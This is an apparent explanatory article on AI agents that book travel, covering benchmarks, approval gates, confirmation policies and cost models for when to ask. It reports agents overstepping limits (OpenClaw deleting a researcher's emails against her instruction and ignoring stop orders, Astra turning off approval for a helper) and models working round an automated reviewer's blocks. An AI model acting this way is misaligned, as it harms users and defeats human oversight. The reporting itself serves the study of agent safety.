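If so, the agent's pass^5 was between 65 and 77 per cent. Another agent succeeded in 78.5 per cent of runs but had a consistency of 0.50, which implies a pass^5 between 38 and 50 per cent. The two agents look similar when each task is run once, but the second is much less dependable. These ranges are estimates from rounded scores on a small set of tasks.

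Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to check the conversations for violations of the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every agent, although the newest models committed fewer violations overall.

Speaking to an agent adds another source of error. Sierra tested three voice systems with background noise, accents and interruptions, and they completed 26 to 38 per cent of tasks, compared with about 85 per cent for text agents with reasoning. A misheard letter in a confirmation code could stop a voice agent from identifying the customer. In some calls, the customer said "yes" to a cancellation and the agent didn't hear it, so it asked again.

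### Longer tasks on a computer

Airline agents in τ-bench use tools designed for them, but many consumer agents have to use ordinary websites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests this more general use of a computer. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one task, involving an expense claim, the agent must find receipts, trace an order through email and bank records, and respond to a message that arrives partway through.

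The benchmark divides each task into about 27 checkpoints on average and reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines them in terms of each task's score s, which ranges from 0 to 1:

- partial score = 100 × the average of s over all tasks
- full completion = 100 × the share of tasks where s = 1

If booking the Chicago trip were a task with 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that got only the flight date wrong would score 96 per cent for partial completion and zero for full completion.

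Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests, fully completing 20.6 per cent of tasks, with a partial score of 54.8 per cent. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that its developers' largest model fully completed 21.2 per cent, with a partial score of 53.3 per cent. *RSIAgent* uses only the 82 tasks that run offline, so its results aren't comparable with these.

The agents could usually handle the individual clicks and commands. They failed because they lost track of constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. An agent that guesses doesn't give the user a chance to correct it, even if the user is ready to answer.

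Most bookings are much shorter than the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of short tasks that rarely involve more than one or two applications. Booking the Chicago trip probably falls between the two benchmarks, since it takes a person minutes but involves an airline, a hotel and a calendar.

### Trying agents on real booking sites

In November 2026, an AFAR journalist tried three Google and Meta products on a real search for a nonstop flight from any Washington-area airport to Cancún, with specific dates and baggage requirements.

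| Product | Time to find a fare | Fare | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini agent | 21 minutes | $767 | Filled in the traveller's details and asked before buying |
| Google's AI Mode | Under 10 seconds | $629 | Gave a link for the journalist to book |
| Meta's Muse | 3 minutes | $629 | Asked whether to book and requested the traveller's details |

In one journalist's trial, the Gemini agent clicked slowly through dozens of Google Flights screens and still missed a cheaper fare. It stopped before the purchase, as an approval gate requires. The journalist doesn't describe completing a purchase with any of the products tested, so the trial can't show whether they would have bought the right ticket. The trial also reflects only one person's experience with one route.

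The trial came after United Airlines announced that it would block unauthorised AI agents from booking its flights. United warned that agents could make unintended purchases or use customers' miles, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. The airline didn't say how often this had happened.

There doesn't appear to be a public error rate for live bookings made by agents. The benchmarks use simulated customers and databases, and the Delta case is a single complaint. There may be few live purchases to study. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, but AI agents accounted for only 500 food orders and four rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

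To calculate an error rate, a company would have to compare a sample of booking records with what users asked for. Complaints alone would understate it, because some users never notice an unwanted extra, and others discover a wrong date only when they try to check in.

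## Which actions make an agent stop and ask

The trigger is the rule that determines which actions need a person's approval, and so when an agent pauses at an approval gate. Developers can put the trigger in the model or in the software around it.

With a model-side trigger, the model decides when to ask. The company trains it to pause before actions with outside effects, and usually repeats the rule in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's request. At the payment page for the Chicago flight, the model has to recognise that the next click will spend money and ask the user instead of clicking, because nothing else prevents the purchase.

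With a software-side trigger, the program that carries out the tool calls has a list of calls that it won't run without approval. The model can send "create order" at any time, but the program holds the order until the user presses Confirm, even if the model forgets the rule or misreads the page. Amazon's leave-booking agent works this way. A model-side trigger doesn't enforce approval, because it relies on the same model whose mistakes the approval step is supposed to catch.

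Software-side triggers suit agents that use named functions, since the name shows what the call will do, but they are harder to apply to agents that work through a browser. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces parts of the instructions that the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted from Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Operator's tools included moving the mouse, scrolling, typing and clicking at a pair of coordinates. A click that enlarges a photo of a hotel room and a click that pays for the room are therefore the same call with different coordinates. Pausing for approval before every click would make the agent useless, so something, usually a model, has to interpret the page to decide which clicks need approval.

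Developers can avoid this problem by leaving payment to the user, as Google does in AI Mode, so that the model can't buy the room even if it fails to request approval.

### An agent that deleted emails without asking

In February 2026, the autonomous agent OpenClaw deleted, without approval, more than 200 emails from the primary inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue was trying out the agent and had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a smaller test inbox where little was at stake.

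Her screenshots showed the agent carrying on while she sent instant messages ordering it to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. Fortune (2026) quoted her description of telling the agent to confirm before acting and then "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox".

Yue's instruction was a model-side trigger, and her orders to stop also depended on the model. The press accounts rest on her own posts, so it is hard to be sure why the agent ignored her. The inbox may have been so large that her instruction got lost among the messages, the way Bui and colleagues think budgets get lost among search results.

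If the software had required Yue's approval for every call to the delete function, it would have held the first deletion regardless of how the model handled her instruction. The agent's weeks of good behaviour were also a poor guide to what it would do later. Similarly, a traveller who tries an agent on a few cheap bookings may learn little about whether it will ask for approval during a long and complicated one.

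### What OpenAI's agents ask about

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published with Operator, explains the rules for the product. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. For example, an agent that buys shoes has to search for them, go to the checkout and complete the purchase. OpenAI's policy required a safeguard for the purchase.

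The instructions that Willison published required Operator to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects". The examples included purchases, deletions, appointments and messages. Operator was told not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart. This spares the user many questions about actions that are easy to undo.

The rule still leaves the model a good deal to interpret:

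- If the whole Chicago trip is one task, its final step is the calendar entry, and a very literal model could pay for the flight and hotel before asking anything. The list of examples makes this reading unlikely, but only the model's judgement rules it out.
- A free fare hold has an outside effect, so the rule seems to call for a question, but asking first would gain the user little.
- Choosing a $35 seat is an intermediate step, so the agent can add it without a question.

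Operator could book hotel rooms, but it refused some other tasks altogether. OpenAI had it decline banking transactions and stock trades, among other tasks. In artificial test cases, it refused 94 per cent of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. The system prompt also ruled out tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes, gambling and song lyrics.

On certain websites, such as email services, the user had to watch Operator work. Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning. This pause seems to have depended on the site and the user's activity, so the model didn't have to recognise a risky action. But a user could be active on the page without following what the agent did.

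OpenAI's current rule for ChatGPT Work covers hard-to-reverse actions and financial or legal commitments, which seems narrower than the earlier rule about "external side effects". Both rules cover paying for a flight, but the agent may no longer have to ask before adding a calendar entry that the user can delete for free.

### Operator's errors with and without confirmations

Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 requests like those it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

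- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a reminder to take medication on the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order

These figures describe an early 2025 model and are mainly of historical interest. They were also imprecise, because five serious errors in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 11 per cent.

OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by approximately 90 per cent, but did not explain how it had calculated this. In a separate test of 607 tasks in 20 categories, Operator asked for confirmation in, on average, 92 per cent of the cases that needed it.

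The two figures are hard to reconcile unless users are very good at spotting errors. If an agent pauses before 92 per cent of its mistakes, the user has to catch 98 per cent of those for the gate to stop 90 per cent overall. The invented values used earlier assume an 80 per cent chance that the error is visible and a 70 per cent chance that the user then refuses. With those values, the gate would stop only 52 per cent of mistakes. OpenAI may have counted a question to the user as a prevented error, or included the effect of other safeguards.

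### Confirmation scores for newer models

OpenAI now publishes separate scores for different kinds of action. The table combines results from its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
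| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

OpenAI doesn't define these scores or give the number of test tasks. They are probably recall figures like Operator's 92 per cent. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to ask before one in 50 of the test's financial transactions and about one in 14 of the actions in the general category. The drop from 1.00 to 0.98 for financial transactions could easily be noise, since it would mean only two tasks in a test of 100. The general score has been between 0.91 and 0.94 for all seven models, so newer models don't seem to be improving in that category.

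A 1-in-50 chance that an agent buys without asking is a small risk for someone booking a single trip. But a company whose agent makes 1,000 purchases a month could expect it to make about 20 of them without asking, if the purchases resemble those in the test. Somebody would presumably have wanted most of those 20.

A single mistake can cause an agent both to take a wrong action and to fail to ask first. Suppose the model misidentifies a "Continue" button as a link to a summary page, when clicking it charges the card. The agent then clicks without asking, because the model hasn't identified the click as a purchase, and the user may not want what it buys. A trigger that relies on the model to decide when to ask is therefore likely to do worse on unwanted purchases than its average score suggests.

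If the scores are recall figures, they also don't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score. The scores don't measure how good the person's answer is either, so a model could score 1.00 for financial transactions even if every user approved a flight on the wrong day.

### Counting unauthorised purchases

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a more informative test. OpenAI gave models tasks in realistic workplace applications for email, browsing, sales and other work, and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised transactions. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, but each could be completed safely.

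Each model did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction about when to pause for approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Model | Unauthorised transactions, without policy | With policy | All harmful outcomes, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
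| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, so the same model could be much more dangerous in a product whose developer left the policy out. GPT-6 Astra depended less on the policy. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and even without the policy it made slightly fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol did with it.

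The policy helped with some things but not with data leaks. Astra leaked data in 4.3 per cent of the relevant cases without it and 4.5 per cent with it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions in one test, but made unauthorised ones 7.4 per cent of the time in another, even with the policy in place. The two tests used different tasks, and OpenAI chose the workplace tasks in the second to provoke mistakes. An agent can also ask about one purchase and then complete another, which would count as a confirmation in the first test and possibly as a failure in the second. Neither figure measures how often the agent makes errors in ordinary travel bookings.

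A more capable model isn't necessarily more careful. Sol is the most capable GPT-5.6 model, but it made more unauthorised transactions than Terra or Luna, both with and without the policy. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, although it rarely did so.

### Asking without waiting

A model-side trigger can also fail after the agent has asked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. According to OpenAI's account, the agent often asked for permission before certain actions (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated.

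Hacking challenges are very different from hotel bookings, and the agent may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, the same could happen if an agent emails to ask about the Chicago flight and gets an out-of-office reply. A software-side trigger that accepts only a press of the Confirm button would keep waiting for that press.

Permission can also change while the agent is working. In late September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle recurring work. In one test, OpenAI changed the circumstances partway through a task, for instance by withdrawing a permission. The agents responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly.

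They did worse when they had to work out for themselves that an earlier permission no longer applied. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks with different limits, often without announcing the change. Agents exceeded their authority with moderate severity in 8.6 per cent of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent when there were ten. None of the violations was severe. A user who lets an agent pay for the Chicago flight and later asks it to look at hotels in Denver relies on it to notice that the second request doesn't include permission to buy.

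### Who can change the trigger

OpenAI puts its confirmation policy in the system message, where it can quickly change the wording if a problem comes up. OpenAI says developers who build on its models can adapt the policy. Two travel apps that use the same model may therefore ask for approval at different points, and OpenAI's published scores may not apply to either.

Employers can also influence when an agent must ask. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that OpenAI describes controls over when a person must confirm a consequential action. Users can state preferences, including standing rules that allow some kinds of action in advance, but a company may decide not to honour all of them. When testers told a dot never to ask for permission, it sometimes failed to ask when it should have. OpenAI revised the policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios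 it retested.

An agent may be able to change a trigger that is set in software. In a simulation, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra. In one task, the user wanted an automated helper to check for failing code every hour and fix it. Astra gave the helper access to every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and put it into service without asking. Serious cases were rare, flagged in about 0.06 per cent of the tasks. But a software hold counts as enforced only if the agent can't access the setting that removes it.

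An agent may also look for another way to complete an action when software blocks its first attempt. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra at the highest reasoning setting. After an automated reviewer (a second model that can block commands) rejected an action, Sol tried to get round the decision in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning or an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

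These situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the models. The results still matter for anyone designing a booking agent, because the hold has to cover every way the agent can pay. If the software holds only the "create order" call for approval, and the agent also has a browser with a saved credit card, the agent can buy the same ticket on the airline's website.

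## How often to ask: the cost of interruption against the cost of error

An agent could ask for approval before every action, but each question takes some of the user's time, and some errors are too cheap to be worth preventing. For a single action, asking pays if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the person rejects), L is the loss if a wrong action goes through, and c is the cost of the interruption. The left side is the average loss the question prevents.

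Suppose an agent is about to book a $400 hotel room, 5 per cent of such bookings are wrong, and the user catches half of the errors when asked to approve. Each interruption takes a minute of the user's time, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. If the room is non-refundable, asking prevents an average loss of $10 per booking, 20 times the cost of the interruption. If the user can cancel for a $10 fee, asking prevents an average loss of only $0.25, which is less than the interruption costs. With these invented values, asking is worthwhile only if a wrong booking would cost the user more than $20.

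The catch rate, d, matters as much as the error rate. If a user approves everything, d is zero, and asking is not justified however large the possible loss.

The rule also leaves out false rejections. Suppose the user wrongly refuses 2 per cent of correct bookings, and each refusal costs $30 because the price has risen by the time the agent tries again. That adds $0.57 to the average cost of asking, which is more than the cost of the interruption. This makes little difference for the non-refundable room, but it could make asking not worthwhile when a mistake would cost less.

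### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This way of deciding when to ask owes much to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes a calendar assistant called LookOut. LookOut read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then used expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

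If q is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is:

EU(act) = q × u(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Asking is usually best at middling values of q, because it bothers the user less than an unwanted action but is slower than performing a wanted one.

For example, suppose a wanted appointment saves the user $5 worth of time, an unwanted one costs $2 to remove, and a question costs $0.50 and always gets a correct answer. Asking beats doing nothing once q, the probability that the user wants the appointment, is above 10 per cent, and acting without asking is best above 75 per cent. If a mistake would instead leave the user with a non-refundable $400 room, the agent should book without asking only when it is about 99.9 per cent sure that the user wants the room.

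These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut gave users more time to read long emails before it offered to help, and let them set the thresholds themselves.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a similar rule to language-model agents. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be now and how good it would be, on average, after the user answered a question. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, the agent saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across this and three other tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

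The model estimates its own uncertainty, so, as with any model-side trigger, mistakes it fails to detect may not prompt a request for approval. This is a good reason to base p on how often the agent's past bookings were wrong rather than on its confidence in the current one.

### What one more question costs

A question can also make the user less careful with the next one, an effect that the $0.50 in the example leaves out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every error up to a certain number of requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones. Asking about every action let through 57 per cent.

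Turan assumed this fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so the percentages aren't predictions, but they do show how fatigue can raise the cost of a question. If an unnecessary question makes the user two percentage points less likely to catch an error when later reviewing the $400 room, it adds 0.05 × 0.02 × $400 = $0.40 to the expected loss, which nearly doubles the cost of the original interruption.

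Users may also switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

One response is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested this with eight models on customer-service tasks, including airline bookings. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question carried a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer.

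| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Loss in task score | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The first few questions therefore produced most of the gain. Some models also gained much more from each question than others. On telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information rule, but it worked less well than a simple cap. It didn't reduce the burden on users, and it gained less per unit of attention.

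The cap covered only optional questions, such as which airport the user prefers, and not confirmations required by a company's policy. A travel agent, human or software, could reasonably save its questions for things only the customer knows, while still asking for approval before payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly concludes, from a simulation with assumed fatigue, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

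The cost of a question also depends on what else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that question the same person, with separate costs for notifying the person, getting an answer and delaying the task. The paper proves that ranking each agent's question by itself can't always give the best order. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early. It could ask whether the user prefers O'Hare or Midway, compare hotels while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer in an old booking.

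### Scheduling checks in a long task

Horvitz's method deals with one decision at a time. In a longer task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the value of a check depends on how much work comes before and after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that places checks to minimise the time a user needs to get a correct result. They based it on a cycle they had observed in users:

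1. **Confirmation:** the user compares the current state with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** if something is wrong, the user goes back to the last check and inspects each step until they find the first error.
3. **Correction:** the user tells the agent what to change.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

In the model, every state after an agent's mistake is wrong until the user intervenes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents on long tasks rarely recover from their first mistake or even detect it, which supports this assumption.

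Let T(i, j) be the expected time to finish the task if the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Let V(i) be the shortest such time over all possible choices of j. Then:

T(i, j) = confirmation time at j
 + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
 + the sum, for each m from i+1 to j, of P(first error is at m) × [time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + correction time + time to redo steps m to j + V(m−1)]

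If the check finds no error, only the rest of the task remains, which takes V(j). If step m was the first to go wrong, diagnosis, correction and redoing add time, and the verified part of the task then ends at step m−1. The equation omits the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

A program solves this by working backwards from the last step, N. There is always a check after step N, and nothing remains after it succeeds, so V(N) = 0. From step N−1, the only possible next check is at N. From step N−2, the program compares a check at N−1 with a check at N and keeps the faster one. It continues back to the start of the task, reusing the values already computed.

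A task with two steps is small enough to work out by hand. The following arithmetic is an illustration of the equation and doesn't come from the paper. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and correction takes none. (Every error needs correcting under any schedule, so Zhou and colleagues also drop correction time when they choose the checks.)

Suppose each step succeeds half the time. If the first step is already verified, the time to finish the second is:

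T = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + T), so T = 4

Checking after each step means going through this twice, which takes 8 units. With a single check at the end, the first error is at step one half the time and at step two a quarter of the time:

T = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + T) + 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 4), so T = 8.5

| Success rate per step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
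| 70% | 4.57 | 4.30 |

When each step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, the extra check saves time overall because it catches errors before the agent builds on them. At 70 per cent, it takes more time than it saves because it interrupts too many correct runs. The schedules with and without the extra check take equally long at a success rate of about 61.8 per cent.

Checks remain worthwhile at higher success rates when a task is longer, because an error found late wastes more work. Zhou and colleagues calculated schedules for a 16-step image-editing task in which a confirmation took 10 seconds, diagnosing a step took 3 and redoing one took 10. When each step succeeded 70 per cent of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 80 per cent, and at 99 per cent only the final check remained.

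### Testing the schedule with users

The cycle came from a formative study in which eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, including travel planning and filling a shopping cart. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. But one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

The most frequent error was a mismatch between the agent's log and its actions. In one travel task, the log recorded a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. A user who checked only the log would have approved the wrong date, no matter how often the agent asked.

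In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did all three tasks twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with only a final check. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them.

The benefit of intermediate checks depended on when the agent made its error. They cut the time taken by about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when it came late. For the Chicago trip, these results favour checking the dates and airports before the agent starts entering passenger details.

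The average probably overstates the benefit for everyday use. The agent made an error in all six of these trials, and the comparison seems to leave out a seventh trial in which it made none. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues used to set the schedule, only about two thirds of runs would contain an error, and in the rest an intermediate check would only take time.

The saving is also small in money, about 30 cents for 36 seconds at $30 an hour. That can add up for someone who uses agents all day, but it doesn't help much in deciding when to approve a $400 payment.

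### Missed errors and payments that can't be redone

The model assumes that the user spots every error at a check. Even in the formative study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel bookings, where it wasn't clear what counted as an error. For example, an agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

A missed error does more damage in this model than a wasted check. Once the user confirms a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, so a later search for the error starts in the wrong place. Missed errors can also make a schedule look faster than it is, because the user spends no time fixing them. In the two-step example with 70 per cent success at each step, 51 per cent of first attempts contain an error. A user who caught only half of those at the final check would accept a wrong result more than a quarter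 of the time, and would finish sooner than a careful user.

The other assumption is that the agent can redo every step. In the main study, redoing a step took 10 or 20 seconds. An agent can edit an image again in that time, but it can't take back a payment.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A hotel payment fails the last condition as soon as the hotel receives it, and usually fails the second because a refund needs the hotel's cooperation. Saving a copy of the shopping cart beforehand doesn't make the payment reversible in this sense.

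A refund may still make up for the mistake, but at a cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) uses the example of a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 units and every other action costs one. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the redo cost in future versions of their model. Some losses cannot be compensated for at all. *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts the actions that cause them in a separate class, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements as irreversible.

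The user therefore needs to approve a payment before the agent makes it, even if the schedule has no check at that point. Otherwise, a more reliable agent could leave the user less protected. At 99 per cent success per step, the 16-step schedule has a single check, after the last step. If that step is the payment, the user checks the booking only after the agent has paid. Zhou and colleagues propose studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the system is.

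Under the asking rule, the agent should book the room with the $10 cancellation fee without asking only if almost all errors are noticed before the cancellation deadline, when the loss is still $10. If one error in ten goes unnoticed until the full $400 is due, the average loss per error is $49, and asking prevents $1.23 of loss on average, more than twice the cost of the interruption. With the values used here, asking is worthwhile once about 2.6 per cent of errors go unnoticed for that long.

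It can also be hard to tell how reversible an action is. When Waghmare and Sufi rated 148 tools a second time, with one of them approving mostly AI-suggested ratings, only 75 ratings matched the originals. Their software puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the least reversible class and asks for approval. That is a sensible default for an agent about to pay a hotel whose cancellation terms it hasn't found.

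## What the approval request shows and what happens while it waits

When a rule calls for approval, the software has to hold the agent's action, sometimes for hours, and then carry out exactly what the person agreed to. For the hotel in the Chicago trip, the process could run like this:

1. The model sends a call to book the room, with the dates, the price and the guest's name.
2. The software holds the call and saves everything it needs to resume the task later.
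3. It notifies the user and adds the request to a list of pending ones.
4. The user accepts, edits or rejects the request. The software records the answer, the time and who gave it.
5. After an acceptance, the software fetches the current price, terms and availability from the hotel's system.
6. If these match what the user approved, the software books the room. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with a new request.

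The software saves its state because people can take a long time to answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, describes a wait that can last for months without keeping the agent running. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a program left running during the wait can stop responding to health checks, and one AWS service then ends the session after 15 minutes. AWS also advises developers to save the full context of the decision before they notify anyone, since the context is usually too long for the notification.

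When the user edits a proposal, the action being approved changes. If the user moves the check-out from Wednesday to Thursday, the price changes and the cancellation deadline may change too. The software should fetch the new values and show them to the user before it pays.

Cloudflare's software lets the person attach a reason to a rejection, which makes the rejection more useful. If the agent knows that a hotel was rejected for being too far from the meeting, it can search for a closer one. Without a reason, it may propose another hotel just as far away.

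### When nobody answers

AWS lists approval steps without a time limit as a common mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. When the time runs out, the software can pass the request to someone else or fall back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the request state what happens if no one answers, and in its example the agent pauses.

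Treating silence as a refusal suits purchases, because a user who doesn't answer may just be unavailable. If the hold on the Chicago flight lapses, the user loses the chance to buy at that price, but if the agent buys a non-refundable ticket after an hour without an answer, the user could lose $430.

Blocking an action until the user approves it can also cause harm. Suppose the meeting moves online, and the agent asks to cancel the hotel an hour before free cancellation ends. If the user doesn't answer in time, blocking the cancellation costs $210. Cancelling without an answer could also be wrong, because the user may still want to go and the room may no longer be available. The agent should ask about such actions well before the deadline, or the user should decide in advance what the agent will do if they don't answer.

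The time limit should depend on the booking. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims waits seven days. In another example, the software sends a reminder after four hours and turns to a manager after 24. Booking.com's preview of a hotel order expires after 15 minutes, so a reminder after four hours would come too late. A private traveller usually has no manager, so the software can only try another channel, such as a text message.

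If the user presses Confirm on an expired request, the software should prepare a new request with current values instead of booking from the old one.

### Why a changed fare needs a new approval

If the airline raises the $430 fare to $490 while the request is waiting, the agent doesn't have approval to buy the ticket, even for the same seat on the same plane, because the user only agreed to spend $430.

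To keep the agent from paying the new price under the old approval, the software has to compare the new offer with the approved one and ask again if the price, dates or refund terms have changed. (Payment systems can also enforce the match cryptographically.)

Asking the user about every small price change would be tiresome, so the user could approve a ceiling, such as "up to $450". The agent could then pay $445 without asking again, but not $490. The ceiling should apply only to the price. The agent should still ask if other terms change, such as when a refundable $430 fare is replaced by a non-refundable $400 one.

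Some approval software makes out-of-date prices more likely. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a program that calls tools, and the software stops the program at any call that needs approval. After approval, the software reruns the program but reuses the saved results of finished calls instead of repeating them. If a fare search finished on Thursday and approval came on Friday, the program would still use Thursday's fare. A developer of a booking agent would need to put a fresh price check inside the booking function, which runs only after approval.

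### Two requests for the same hotel

Suppose the agent has put the $430 flight on hold, but the hotel has raised its price from $210 to $240 a night since the agent's search. The agent could simply ask:

> Book the hotel?

A user who remembers a total of $850 will probably accept, and the trip will cost $910. The agent could instead show this:

> **Pay $480 for this hotel?**
>
> Larkin Hotel, Chicago, one room
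>
> Monday 16 to Wednesday 18 November 2026, two nights
>
> Total price: $480, including taxes and fees
>
> Refund terms: cancelling costs $240; no refund if you don't arrive
>
> Guest: Helen Marsh
>
> Different from your request: with the flight, the trip costs $910. You asked for less than $900.
>
> Please answer by 15:10. No answer means no booking.
>
> [Pay $480] [Change] [Don't book]

The two requests reveal different errors:

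| Error | "Book the hotel?" | Longer request |
|---|---|---|
| The room is for the following week | Hidden | Visible in the dates |
| The trip is over budget | Hidden | Visible in the line on differences |
| The room is expensive to cancel | Hidden | Visible in the refund terms |
| The booking is in a colleague's name | Hidden | Visible in the guest's name |
| The user only wanted to know the price | Visible | Visible |
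| The hotel is far from the meeting | Hidden | Visible only if the user looks it up |
| An equally good room costs less elsewhere | Hidden | Hidden |

The short request lets the user catch overreach by the agent but little else. The longer one also lets the user catch most errors in carrying out the booking, but it doesn't show hotels the agent never found.

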